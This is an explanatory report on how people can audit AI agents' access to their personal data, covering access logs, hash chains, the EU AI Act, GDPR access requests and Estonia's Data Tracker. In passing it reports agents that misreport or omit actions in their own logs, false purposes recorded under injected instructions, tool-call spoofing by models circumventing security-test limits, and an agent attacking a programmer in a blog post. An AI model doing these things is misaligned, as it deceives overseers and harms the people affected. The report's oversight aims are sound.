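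Looser explanations also cover more accesses that have no good reason. Fabbri and LeFevre mixed the real log with an equal number of fake accesses that paired random users with random patients. When they used appointments, visits and documents with the broadest inferred groups, about 93 percent of the explained accesses were real. Adding the orders lowered this to 66 percent. Real snoops are also harder to catch than random pairs. For example, if a nurse looked up a neighbour being treated on her own ward, the system would probably find an explanation for the access.

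A clinic that copied the method for an agent would need to leave out two kinds of template. The first accepts earlier access as a reason for later access, so if an agent opened the former patient's record by mistake every Monday, each access from the second Monday on would count as explained. The second relies on groups inferred from shared access, so an agent that opens records for every department could be counted as everyone's colleague. Unlike a nurse's task, the agent's is written down, so the clinic can require a waiting-list entry for that particular job and accept no other reason.

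Patients also need explanations and some grouping, because the Michigan log works out at about 36 accesses per patient in a single week. If 6 percent of a week's accesses lacked an explanation, that would be 270,000, far too many for a compliance office to check one by one. Fabbri and LeFevre proposed showing patients the explanations and letting them report suspicious accesses that had none, but their experiment used de-identified data and did not test how patients would respond. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection* (2026) lists limited context, a focus on single providers and a lack of validated measures among the gaps in early work on hospital logs, and all three also apply to an agent that works across several companies.

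### How operators and agents can game the log

A deployer that wants few complaints can log purposes too vague for anyone to dispute, such as "service improvement", which is true of almost anything. A short list of permitted purposes guards against this if each purpose is tied to a record that staff can look up, such as a waiting-list number or an order. A deployer can still pick the wrong purpose, so someone has to check a sample of entries against the facts.

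Spot checks of this kind are much better at catching repeated improper reads than isolated ones. Checking 40 of the agent's 400 reads would very probably find at least one of the 30 bad ones. If only one read in 10,000 were improper, the same 40 checks would have a 0.4 percent chance of finding it. The person whose record was read has a better chance of finding it if she reads her log at all. Checkers should also phone a few patients, in case the clinic's own list is wrong.

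An entry such as "The assistant processed 400 records" is accurate but useless to the former patient, because it hides what the agent did with any one record. Still, a patient with 36 entries a week needs some of them combined. The deployer can combine repeated reads of one person's record by one agent for one purpose, as long as the patient can open the group and see each read. It should never combine entries across people. An auditor can test this by comparing how many record numbers the database returned with how many people received an entry.

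An agent that writes its own log may get it wrong, even if nobody intends to deceive. It may leave out a failed attempt or describe a task as it understood it rather than as it happened. Instructions hidden in a document might also lead it to record a false purpose. Kainan and Hershman cite an independent review of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which found tool-call spoofing (presumably faked calls or results) in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. Those transcripts came from models that were circumventing the limits of a security test, so the figure is weak evidence about booking agents, but it is a good reason not to accept a transcript as the only proof of what happened.

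Records kept by the system the agent acts on are more reliable than the agent's own log. The patient database can record every read, whether or not the agent logs it. If the database shows 400 reads and the agent's log shows 370, the 30 missing reads are worth investigating. A deployer that does not control the system can route the agent's traffic through a proxy, a separate program that records each call. Kainan and Hershman recommend keeping session logs out of the agent's reach, though they describe a design and report no results from running it.

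Neither the database nor the proxy can determine why the agent wanted a record, so the purpose must still come from the task. Both also miss any access that bypasses them, such as an agent opening a spreadsheet of patients that somebody exported and left in a shared folder. Outside organisations can supply some of the missing evidence. For example, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its web requests so that the receiving site can verify where they came from, according to Bengio and colleagues. The Philadelphia police received a false tip through a web form. If the agent had signed its request and the police website had checked the signature, the police could have known that software had sent the tip.

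### What a hash chain adds

Whoever stores a log can edit it later, even if it was accurate when recorded. The usual defence combines an append-only log, which lets systems add entries but not change old ones, with a hash chain, which exposes any change made anyway. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code. Changing one character of the text produces a completely different code, and finding another text with the same code is practically impossible. In a hash chain, the system calculates each entry's code from that entry's contents and the previous entry's code. The codes below are invented, and real ones are much longer.

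| Entry | Contents | Code of previous entry | Own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8:41:08, booking agent read record 2217 | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 8:41:09, booking agent read record 2218 | 7c1e | a94b |
| 3 | 8:41:10, booking agent read record 2219 | a94b | 03d8 |

If the clinic deletes entry 2 after the former patient complains, entry 3 still contains the code a94b, which now belongs to no entry. If the clinic instead changes 2218 to 2220, entry 2's code changes and no longer matches the a94b in entry 3.

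The clinic could get around this by recalculating every code from the altered entry onwards. The chain would fit together again, but its last code would no longer be 03d8. Somebody outside the clinic therefore has to hold the old code. An auditor or a patients' association can do this without holding patient data, because the code alone reveals practically nothing. Everyone who checks the log should have the same code, or the clinic could keep two logs and show one to patients and the other to auditors.

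Regular outside copies also expose late entries. If the clinic deposits its latest code every hour, an entry dated 8:41 but added to the chain after the noon deposit is clearly late. Entries added since the last deposit don't have this protection, so more frequent deposits leave fewer entries exposed.

A hash chain cannot reveal an entry that nobody wrote. If the read of record 2218 was never logged, the entries for 2217 and 2219 would still form a valid chain. An entry that gives a false purpose also passes every check, because the chain preserves it as written. Kainan and Hershman similarly note that a valid digital signature shows that a particular signer produced a statement, but not that the statement is complete or true, and that it does not stop anyone deleting the statement. Bengio and colleagues describe an IBM framework as using cryptography to make logs "tamper-proof", but "tamper-evident"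 would be more accurate, and only for tampering after an entry is written.

Permanent entries can also conflict with a legal duty to delete personal data. The clinic can avoid this by keeping the personal details in a separate store and putting only codes calculated from them in the chain. It can then delete the details and leave the chain intact. The clinic should calculate each entry's code from the details and a random value, and delete that value along with the details. Otherwise, someone could try every record number until one produced the right code.

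### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act's logging rules serve providers, deployers and regulators. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the events must be relevant to identifying risks and to monitoring by the provider and the deployer. The article sets a minimum list of fields only for remote biometric identification systems, such as face recognition in a crowd. The list includes the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the article does not expressly require the log to identify the people whose data the system used.

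Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law says otherwise. Article 26(6), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 26*, puts the same duty on deployers. Six months is short for oversight that depends on affected people. A patient who first learns after seven months that an agent read her record might find that the clinic has lawfully deleted the log she needs.

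None of this applies until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, or 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set these delayed dates and exempts systems already in use before the relevant date unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The technical standards are also late. As of October 2026, only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk AI had been published, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

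The booking agent may never come under these rules. The Annex III areas include employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, reports that under the Commission's draft guidelines, systems for triaging emergency patients may qualify as high-risk. An agent that only fills cancelled slots at a skin clinic is very different from such a system.

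Even where the rules apply, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) give affected people no general right to see the logs. Article 26(11) requires deployers to tell people when an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about them, but not to give them a record of what the system did. The 2026 changes strengthened access to documentation for public bodies that protect fundamental rights, but not for individuals. A patient who wants to see the log entries has to rely on data protection law or on the deployer's willingness to show them.

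### The privacy cost of a fuller log

A log detailed enough to settle a complaint is also a new collection of sensitive data. If the activity log saves the result of every tool call, it contains the consultation notes of all 400 patients, copied from a database that may have much stricter controls. Bengio and colleagues report Google's warning that logs become targets for attack and need protection of their own. The patient's version carries risks too. A husband who picks up his wife's phone and reads "Oncology opened your record" can learn something she had not told him.

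Staff also lose some privacy. Chan and colleagues warn that as agents take over more of people's activities, information about an agent may amount to information about its user. The clinic's log would show what the receptionist asked for and when, and a manager could use it to measure her work. Some companies that supply language models promise business customers not to log inputs or outputs. This avoids creating another copy of patients' notes, but it leaves only the clinic able to reconstruct what the model read.

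Chan and colleagues suggest limiting how much detail a reader gets and how many records. At the clinic, managers could see monthly totals, each patient could see her own entries, and an investigator who gives a reason could see the full trace of a single run. For most purposes, the log doesn't need to include the contents of the records. A record number, the sections opened and a hash of the text are enough to show what the agent read, as long as the original is still in the database.

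Deciding how long to store data is the hardest trade-off, because the data that would do the most damage in a leak is also what an investigator needs to find the cause of a problem. The access log contains little detail, so the clinic can keep it for years. It could delete the full trace after the legal minimum or a somewhat longer period. If a patient questions an entry, though, the clinic should keep the trace of the whole run until it has answered her. Searching everyone's notes for passing mentions of other people is harder to justify, because the clinic would have to process its most sensitive text to produce entries that will often be wrong.

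## Obtaining the log by legal request under the GDPR

Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, lets people in the EU send a deployer an access request even if it has not offered them an access log. The EU's highest court has held that the response must cover when and why staff looked at a person's record.

### From the request to the courts

Anyone can ask an organisation whether it is using data about them. They don't have to be a customer or an EU citizen, fill in a form or give a reason. The former patient could make the request by email. Her sister, whose breast cancer the notes mention, could ask too, but the clinic would have to find the mention and withhold anything that exposed the former patient.

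The clinic must say whether it holds data about the person and provide a copy, free the first time. It must also state where the data came from, why the clinic uses it, who has received it and how long the clinic will keep it. If the clinic makes certain automated decisions about the person, it has to explain them.

The organisation that receives the request has one month to answer. It can take two more if the request is complex or it has many requests to handle, but it must explain the delay within the first month. If it reasonably doubts who is asking, it can require proof of identity. It may refuse or charge a fee if it can show that a request is "manifestly unfounded or excessive". It can also leave out material that would harm other people's rights, such as other patients' data or a supplier's trade secrets, and national laws add further exceptions.

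If the clinic refuses, it must tell the former patient why and how she can challenge the refusal. She can complain to the national data protection authority, sue the clinic, or do both. If the authority tells her nothing for three months, she can take it to court.

These periods matter because the log may expire before they end. Suppose she writes on 2 November 2026 about the read on 12 October, and the clinic deletes its logs after six months. With the extension, the clinic has until 2 February 2027 to answer. If its answer is incomplete and she complains, the authority can take until early May just to report on progress, about three weeks after the clinic has deleted the log.

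### What the former patient should ask for

A request for "all my data" would probably produce a copy of her medical file and no log. She would do better with something like this:

> Under Article 15 of the GDPR, please send me a copy of the data you hold about me, and the following information for 1 May to 2 November 2026:
>
> 1. The date and time of each occasion a person or software opened, searched, copied or changed my record.
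> 2. The purpose of each access, and the appointment, referral or other entry that gave a reason for it.
> 3. Which parts of my record the person or software opened.
> 4. Whether AI software carried out the access, what you call that software, and which team gave it the task.
> 5. The name of every outside company that received my data, including the software's supplier and the company that runs its AI model.
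> 6. Any note, score, ranking or prediction the software produced about me.
> 7. If software made a decision about me, which of my data it used and how, and what would have changed the result.
>
> I moved away in 2024 and am not waiting for an appointment. Please keep all logs for this period until you have answered me and any complaint is over.

The Court's ruling on bank staff supports the first two points. The fifth rests on *Österreichische Post* (2023), in which the Court held that people can normally insist on the names of actual recipients rather than categories such as "IT suppliers". The law is least clear on the fourth. She does not have to mention moving away, but doing so helps the clinic's staff know what to look for and shows that she wants to check whether her data was used lawfully.

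### The bank employee who asked who had looked

In 2014 an employee and customer of the Finnish bank Pankki S learned that colleagues had looked at his customer data several times. According to SCL's *CJEU says individuals have the right to know when and why* (2023), he doubted that this was lawful. In May 2018, soon after the GDPR began to apply, he asked the bank who had looked, exactly when, and why. The bank refused to name the employees because their identities were their own personal data. It did explain the lookups, saying they had ruled out a suspected conflict of interest.

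The Finnish data protection authority sided with the bank, and the dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). The CJEU held in *Pankki S* (2023) that the customer was entitled to the dates and purposes of the lookups, even though they took place before the GDPR applied. He had no general right to the employees' names, because staff who follow their employer's instructions do not count as outside recipients of the data. The bank had to name them only if he needed the names to exercise his rights effectively, and only after taking the employees' own rights into account.

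A summary on the legal news site Mondaq suggests that this exception may justify naming staff when the person asking needs the name to check that the access was lawful, or when staff acted without the employer's instructions. This can put the person asking in an awkward position, since a patient who suspects her ex-husband, for example, may need the name to find out whether he had a work reason to open her file. According to the law firm CLEMENS, the Danish data protection authority's rule of thumb is that the organisation should give the name if the person states a specific purpose for wanting it, unless this would violate the employee's rights. Somebody who asks for the whole log out of general interest may not get names, so telling the clinic about her suspicion may help the patient.

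An AI agent has no privacy to weigh against the patient's, so the bank's reason for refusing in *Pankki S* does not apply. That doesn't give her a right to know which agent read her record. Article 15 lists what an organisation must disclose, and the tool it used is not on the list. She would have to argue that she can't check the read without knowing which agent did it. This is a good argument, because otherwise she might blame the receptionist for the agent's faulty search. But *Pankki S* was about human staff, so a clinic could reasonably say that the case leaves the point open.

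If the clinic says whose task the agent was carrying out, it identifies the receptionist, so the Court's test for naming staff applies again. The supplier might also object to revealing the agent's instructions or security settings. Neither concern is a good reason to hide the product's name or the fact that software read the record.

The idea of acting outside instructions also fits agents poorly. Depending on how one interprets its task, the booking agent either followed its instructions too literally or exceeded them. With a human employee, whether they exceeded their instructions may decide whether the patient gets a name and whom she can hold responsible. With an agent, the clinic should have to account for the read in both cases, because it chose the software and gave it the login.

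### Explaining an automated decision

For some decisions, Article 15 also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". A patient could use this to find out why the agent moved him down the waiting list, which a log of reads would not show. The CJEU interpreted the phrase in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), usually called *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The CJEU held that the explanation must enable the person to understand the decision and challenge it.

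The company has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, according to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. It does not have to hand over its algorithm, and a complicated formula would not be enough. The Court suggested that telling the person how different data would have changed the result might be enough. If the company says the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the disputed material to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see.

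A useful answer to the patient ranked 214th of 370 would be, "The assistant predicted from your name and postcode that you might miss the appointment. With a postcode in the town centre, you would have ranked 90th." But the clinic may not know what the language model relied on, and the model's explanation may be wrong. The clinic could test the postcode's effect by changing only the postcode and rerunning the ranking several times, in case the results vary between runs.

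The right to this explanation covers only decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. A decision may still be covered if a person passes on the result. Arthur Cox points to the Court's earlier *SCHUFA* ruling, under which a credit score can count as the decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. In a Dutch case over Uber's deactivation of drivers' accounts, the court found that Uber had not shown meaningful human intervention for three of the four drivers. According to *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026), Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome. A receptionist who approves 370 rankings with one click would be open to the same criticism. Whether the effect is significant would depend on the appointment, so a delayed skin cancer check would probably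 qualify but a delayed cosmetic treatment probably would not.

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation, which can apply even when a human makes the final decision. A person can ask a deployer to explain a decision based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III if the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must describe the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

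Article 86 of the AI Act would help few people in the clinic example. A booking agent may not be high-risk, and reading 30 irrelevant files is not a decision about anyone. The article also excludes systems for critical infrastructure, allows exceptions in other laws, and applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Even a person who qualifies can use it only to get an explanation, not the log. It is also unclear whether anyone can rely on the article yet, because it is outside the chapter whose start the EU delayed but depends on the high-risk classification rules inside that chapter.

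### How organisations answer

Many organisations answer access requests badly or not at all. For *How Do App Vendors Respond to Subject Access Requests?*, Kröger, Lindemann and Herrmann (2020) sent requests to the makers of 225 mobile apps popular in Germany, in three rounds between 2015 and 2019. Depending on the round, 19 to 26 percent of the companies were unreachable or never replied, and only 15 to 53 percent of requests succeeded. Between 7 and 13 percent of responses contained misleading statements. The success rate fell between the GDPR's start in 2018 and the last round, which suggests that some companies prepared for the new law and later put less effort into compliance.

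Those figures are several years old, and the people asking could not always tell what a company had left out. *Lessons in VCR Repair* (Samarin, Kothari and colleagues, 2023) checked for such omissions under a similar right in Californian law, by recording the data that 109 Android apps sent over the network and comparing it with the developers' answers. Of the 69 developers that gave a substantive reply, all but one supplied specific pieces of personal data. Yet 55 of the 69 apps had collected identifiers that the developers did not disclose, and 21 had collected undisclosed location data. A user who saw only the reply would probably have thought it complete. The former patient would be in the same position if the clinic searched the agent's log but forgot the database's log.

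Regulators have judged compliance more favourably. In January 2025, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, published a coordinated review of the right of access covering 1,185 organisations. Two-thirds of the 32 participating authorities rated compliance as average to high. The authorities also found problems, including missing written procedures, overly broad use of the exceptions and excessive demands for identity documents. The review relied heavily on what organisations said about their own practices, so it is weaker evidence than the results of real requests.

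Checking identity too little is also dangerous. For *GDPArrrrr* (2019), James Pavur sent requests in the name of Casey Knerr, Pavur's co-author and partner, who had agreed to the test. Of 83 companies that held data about Knerr, 24 percent handed it over without verifying who was asking. An access log would be useful to an abusive partner, since it can show which clinics someone visits and when. A clinic should send the log to contact details it has already verified, and check identity carefully when those details are out of date, as with the former patient.

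The requests in these studies were for the data companies held, not for records of who had read it. The rates for logs could well be worse, because the person answering the request has to know that the logs exist and think of them as the patient's data.

### When a request counts as abuse

Some people send access requests hoping to be refused. In the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-526/24* (2026), known as *Brillen Rottler*, a man in Austria signed up for the newsletter of a family-run optician in Germany and sent the optician an access request 13 days later. The optician refused, saying that he routinely joined newsletters, requested his data and then claimed compensation. Greenberg Traurig notes that lawyers call this practice "GDPR hopping". The man said his request was legitimate and claimed at least €1,000 for the refusal.

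On 19 March 2026 the Court held that even a first request can be abusive. The organisation must show that the person made the request to create the conditions for compensation, rather than to learn how their data was used and check that the use was lawful. Evidence can include many earlier requests followed by compensation claims, how the person supplied the data, and how soon afterwards they made the request. Someone whose own conduct was the main cause of the damage cannot claim compensation for it. The Court left the Arnsberg local court to decide whether the optician's refusal was justified.

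The ruling gives small businesses a defence without threatening someone like the former patient, who gave the clinic her data years ago to get treatment. An organisation that wrongly refuses a request can also face a claim for damages. Faegre Drinker's *Court of Justice of the European Union Rules That a First Data* (2026) therefore advises companies to improve how they handle requests and not to treat the judgment as a reason to refuse difficult ones.

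The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law proposed in November 2025, would go further. It would let organisations refuse access requests from people who abuse the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data". An organisation would need only reasonable grounds to believe that a request was excessive, and under the accompanying text, "overly broad and undifferentiated requests" should count as excessive. The wording about purposes could catch people with genuine disputes, such as the dental patient in *FT v DW* (2023), whom the Court allowed to obtain a free first copy of their records to prepare a negligence claim.

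Critics say the change would weaken a main tool for uncovering unlawful uses of data. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that organisations could refuse, delay or charge for requests they allege are abusive. Researchers at the European Trade Union Institute applied the proposals to four past workplace disputes, including one in which Uber drivers used access requests to investigate the company's algorithms. According to Turki, they concluded that workers might have to write more specific requests, contest refusals or pay for legal help to get information their employer already holds. The analysis is legal reasoning by an institute with a side in the argument, but the risk follows fairly directly from the Commission's wording.

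Businesses point to the work involved. CLEMENS describes access requests as demanding for most companies and authorities. In a survey of German companies by the trade association Bitkom, *Wirtschaft will Entlastung beim Datenschutz* (2026), nine in ten wanted reform of the GDPR and its enforcement. Bitkom singles out documentation duties as the main burden, so the survey offers little evidence of how often people abuse access requests. *Brillen Rottler* already lets companies refuse manufactured claims if they can prove the abuse, so the Commission's extra latitude would matter most when companies can't prove it.

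Member states have pulled back from part of the proposal. The June draft of their position, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), would let an organisation refuse a request if it can demonstrate that the requester had an "abusive intention". Its examples include offering to withdraw a request in return for a benefit, and asking solely to obtain compensation for an alleged infringement. Another is an intention "to adversely affect a judicial procedure", which an employer might try to use against a worker who is suing it. In *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, the Swedish employers' federation Svenskt Näringsliv criticised the Council for retreating from simplification.

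According to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), the member states agreed their final position on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against. The wording on access may have changed since June. Parliament is expected to settle its own position in February 2027, and the two sides can negotiate only after that. Until they agree on a new law, the GDPR still applies as the Court interpreted it in March.

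A chatbot can write a three-page request in seconds, while the clinic may have to search several systems and remove other patients' details before it can answer. A chatbot could also help the many patients who couldn't write the letter on their own. Neither the GDPR nor the Council's June draft treats a request differently because software wrote it. Length and legal jargon are now poor signs of bad faith, since an honest person using a chatbot produces them too. The pattern the Court described, many requests followed by demands for money, is a better sign, although AI makes that easier too. If a request is too broad, the clinic can ask the person to narrow it. A clinic that already links log entries to patients would also find most of the answer in one place.

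### Suspicion comes first

The bank's customer already knew about the lookups when he asked who was responsible for them and why they were made. Access requests suit this kind of inquiry because the organisation must state dates and purposes. The person can compare these with what they know and go to a regulator if the answer looks wrong. But the process can be slow. The Court ruled five years after his request and nine years after he learned of the lookups.

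The former patient has no such clue, because nothing in her life changed when the agent read her record. She has no reason to write to a clinic she left two years ago. If one person in a thousand requested their log during the six months before the clinic deleted it, the chance that at least one of the 30 would do so is about 3 percent. Even that person would have to ask for the log specifically and get a complete answer.

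An answer also covers only the past. If she had asked in September, she would have learned nothing about the read in October, and asking again every few months could lead the clinic to call her requests excessive. Each request would take staff time that an automatic display would not. She also has to know whom to ask. Scott Shambaugh, the programmer whom an agent attacked in a blog post, could not have sent a request to the agent's operator because the operator was anonymous. If the operator was a private person using the agent for purely personal purposes, the GDPR would not have applied to them.

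## Giving everyone a standing view of the log, as Estonia does

An access request helps people who already suspect something. With a standing view, a person can check her log without suspecting anything and find an entry she would never have thought to ask about. Estonia has offered its residents such a view for state databases since 2017, through the Data Tracker (Andmejälgija in Estonian). The state built it to show lookups by public bodies, without AI agents in mind, but in two of its best-documented cases the fault was in software that looked up far more people than necessary.

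### What a resident sees

A resident opens the tracker on the state portal, eesti.ee, or in the state's phone app, and logs in with her national digital identity. The login confirms who she is, so she avoids the separate identity checks that make access requests slow or unsafe. People without an Estonian identity code can't use the tracker.

When someone opens the tracker, it sends a live query to each connected database over X-Road, the network through which Estonian state systems exchange data. Each database returns its own entries about that person. Because the portal doesn't keep a copy of everybody's log, there is no single store of everyone's access history to steal, but the view depends on what each database sends. A database that hasn't connected sends nothing, and the person could easily take that to mean that nobody looked at their data there.

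*Täitemenetluse seadustiku ning tsiviilkohtumenetluse seadustiku ja täitemenetluse seadustiku rakendamise seaduse muutmise seaduse*, the justice ministry's explanation of a 2025 bill, describes the work needed to connect a database to the tracker. An agency first decides which kinds of query the tracker should show and which it should leave out. Its developers then create the log entries, convert older log data, build the X-Road service and add a screen where staff can manage exclusions. Residents see the resulting entries but aren't shown which kinds of query the agency decided to leave out.

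Each entry says who looked, when and for what purpose. Suppose the clinic with the booking agent were in Estonia, and the agent had opened the former patient's national health record. Her entry might read like this invented one:

> 12 October 2026, 8:41. Hillside Clinic. Health record. Provision of health care.

She would know at once that something was wrong, because she left the clinic two years ago. A current patient who wasn't waiting for an appointment couldn't tell, because "provision of health care" covers almost anything a clinic does. The entry also doesn't show that software read the record, who gave it the task or which parts it opened. If the agent had read only the clinic's own patient database, she would see no entry at all, because the tracker covers data held by the state and includes private companies only where they take part in a public service.

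She can write to the organisation named in an entry and ask about that exact lookup, which is much easier to answer than a request for everything. If the reply doesn't satisfy her, she can complain to the Data Protection Inspectorate, Estonia's regulator.

### Relatives in the log

Soon after the tracker opened in March 2017, people began to find lookups they couldn't explain, such as a doctor accessing their data when they hadn't had an appointment in some time. The newspaper Eesti Päevaleht reported the cause, which is summarised in *State systems illegally passing around personal data on massive scale* by ERR News, the English service of Estonia's public broadcaster. Whenever a family doctor opened a patient's data, the system also fetched the patient's immediate relatives and their identity codes, so each relative's log showed a lookup that nobody had intended.

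Besides the health system, the report named the Unemployment Insurance Fund and notaries. The Inspectorate's spokeswoman, Maire Iro, said the tracker had shown that many institutions used the broader query even for services that didn't require relatives' data, and that these institutions were already improving their systems.

This is the best Estonian precedent for the booking agent. The doctors had a proper reason to open their patients' records, and the receptionist had one to fill appointments, but in both cases a badly written query included other people. An engineer could have found the fault by reading the query, but apparently nobody did, or nobody thought it mattered, until the relatives could see the result.

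The relatives could not see the cause, though. An entry that names a doctor can lead the reader to blame the doctor, and someone had to compare many such entries to recognise a design fault. Even then, the Inspectorate had no complete list of the institutions affected. ERR News doesn't report how many people noticed. It gives the fines for passing on data in this way as €1,200 for an individual and €32,000 for an organisation, but doesn't report that anyone had to pay one.

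### Two runs through the land register

Estonian law lets anyone find out who owns a property. The electronic land register records every search under the searcher's name and charges for some searches, to discourage idle searching. In early 2024 a private individual searched it by identity code about 189,000 times, mostly between 28 February and 4 March.

People complained, and the regulator opened a case. Its decision, Andmekaitse Inspektsioon's *Noomitus ja menetluse lõpetamise teade* (2024), depended on why the person had searched. The GDPR doesn't cover looking up a neighbour's house out of personal interest, but this person wanted to start a business and had assumed that public data could be used freely for that. The Inspectorate held that a commercial purpose needed a legal basis, such as an interest that outweighed the rights of the people looked up, and that the person had none. The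 person, who by then had deleted the data and cooperated with the inquiry, received a reprimand.

It happened again less than seven weeks after that reprimand, when software on a private individual's computer and server made more than 100,000 searches between 24 and 27 June. The program took identity codes from the business register without selecting anyone in particular. According to Andmekaitse Inspektsioon's *Noomitus ja menetluse lõpetamise teade isikuandmete kaitse asjas* (2024), the person seems to have done this to practise programming. The Inspectorate did not accept that this was a household activity. It issued a second reprimand and advised anyone who wants to develop such skills to use a test environment.

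The June decision says that the searches left entries in people's Data Tracker and that several people then contacted the Inspectorate. It adds that the individual could judge the effect from the reactions and questions of the people searched, which suggests that some had also written to the individual directly. The decision on the earlier run says only that complaints came in. The tracker very likely prompted those too, but only the June decision mentions the tracker entries.

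The land register case overstates how well affected people catch what experts miss. The 189,000 searches over six days averaged one every 2.7 seconds, day and night, so a simple alarm on the number of searches per login would have gone off within the hour. Neither decision records whether the register's staff had noticed. So many people were searched that only a tiny share of them needed to check the log and complain. An affected person would be much less likely to notice a run of 400 lookups.

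The complaints did provide a reason to ask what the searches were for. A count can show that somebody is searching on a huge scale, but the first case depended on what the searcher meant to do with the results. An AI agent running under one person's login would look much the same in the log as these two programs did. The entry would name the person, and somebody would have to ask them what the software was for.

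### Doctors, neighbours and small fines

The Inspectorate's standard example of misuse is a health worker who opens a file without a reason to, such as a doctor who looks up a neighbour who isn't their patient. The penalty is typically no more than €100. Maarja Kirss, the Inspectorate's head of cooperation, discusses the tracker in Plantera's *With the data tracker, visibility prevents misuse*, an interview for the e-Governance Academy's podcast.

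An affected person is well placed to catch this because she knows which doctors treat her, but an unfamiliar name is weak evidence by itself. The Inspectorate receives more than 3,000 inquiries a year on all subjects, and Kirss says questions, mostly about whether something is allowed, now outnumber complaints. Plantera doesn't report how many inquiries start with the tracker or how many lead to a finding of misuse.

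Kirss also calls the tracker a preventive mechanism. Deterrence may well be its largest benefit, but Kirss gives no measurement of it in the interview. Complaints are a poor guide, because a tracker that works will make people complain more even while snooping falls. A better test would be whether the share of lookups with no matching appointment or case falls after a database connects to the tracker. Hospitals already have methods for finding such lookups, like the one Fabbri and LeFevre tested in Michigan.

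The land register gives some reason to doubt that fear of exposure deters people. Its searches carried the searcher's name, yet both runs of searches went ahead. Perhaps both people believed they were doing nothing wrong and so had no exposure to fear. A deployer who had never considered how widely an agent searched would be undeterred for much the same reason.

Daily Baltic's *Estonia moves to expand data tracker to 300 databases* (2026), which summarises a report by ERR, quotes Estonia's justice and digital minister, Liisa Pakosta, as saying that the tracker helped identify several cases of misuse and even a cyberattack. It gives no details of any of them, so the relatives and the June searches are better evidence of what the tracker detects.

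### Bank statements that left no entry

In 2025 Estonia learned of misuse that the tracker had not shown. The Chancellor of Justice, an independent official who checks whether laws and public bodies respect the constitution, found that agencies had been obtaining bank data without a proper legal basis. They did this through the enforcement register, which carries agencies' questions to banks as well as orders to freeze accounts.

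The affair centred on the Financial Intelligence Unit, which looks for money laundering. The law gave it access to basic account information, but it had obtained around 2,000 full statements, according to Via Baltica's *Estonia*. A statement lists every payment a person has made or received, so it can reveal their doctor, their church and where they spend their weekends.

Part of the cause was administrative. When the register replaced an older system on 1 January 2024, every agency with access to the old one automatically kept its access, officials told the Chancellor. Agencies then sent tens of thousands of inquiries in 14 months, though they investigated fewer people than that number suggests. Maris Lauri, a member of parliament and former justice minister, explained in ERR News' *Reform MP* that one inquiry about one person can produce more than 60 rows. An agency that doesn't know where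 someone banks asks eight or nine banks, and it asks separately whether an account exists, what its number is and how much it holds. She added that agencies rarely ask for full statements.

Baltic News' *Justice chancellor*, a repost of an ERR report, says the Chancellor, Ülle Madise, was looking into concerns that agencies were reading bank data without account holders' knowledge or consent. Madise then asked the justice ministry and the state centre that runs the register for information. The article doesn't say who raised the concerns. A tip from an affected person may have started the review, but these reports don't show that one did.

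Account holders could not have found the inquiries in the tracker. Estonia's Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs says people had no way to see who had asked their banks about them. The register passed on the banks' answers without storing their contents for later display, and it kept data on each inquiry for only 30 days. The agency that made an inquiry recorded the purpose and legal basis in its own systems, which it was not yet required to connect to the tracker.

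If the tracker had shown account holders that the Financial Intelligence Unit had taken their statements, some would surely have been alarmed, and a complaint might have led the Inspectorate to the same legal question a year earlier. But agencies may hide inquiries during an investigation, and Lauri said that people often get no answer when they ask whether the unit has investigated them. An entry that did appear would have given a proper-sounding reason, like "prevention of money laundering". The fault was that no statute allowed the unit to have the statements, and an ordinary account holder can't check that from memory. Checking it was a job for a lawyer with the power to demand information, and inattention by account holders was not why the tracker failed here.

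### No log, no access

Parliament and the government responded with both kinds of oversight. For the Financial Intelligence Unit, they mainly added expert review. Pakosta suspended the unit's access in the summer of 2025. Madise raised new objections to a first attempt to write the unit's powers into law, saying in ERR News' *Justice chancellor* that parliament had to weigh each case separately and make any access a clear exception to banking secrecy.

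Parliament approved a later version in October 2026. According to Daily Baltic's *Parliament approves rules for financial intelligence unit to regain bank-data access* (2026), the unit may ask for a statement only when it needs one for a specific proceeding and can't get the information another way. It must log each request and document why it was necessary, and the Inspectorate will review the requests regularly. At the end of October, the law was waiting to be signed by Madise, who had become president by then.

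The government proposed that every agency using the register would have to connect its systems to the Data Tracker before it could send inquiries to banks. The proposal exempted security agencies when they carry out intelligence work, and gave the police and the Internal Security Service until 1 October 2026 to connect. The Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs expected little trouble because the tracker already existed and, in its view, connecting took little work or time.

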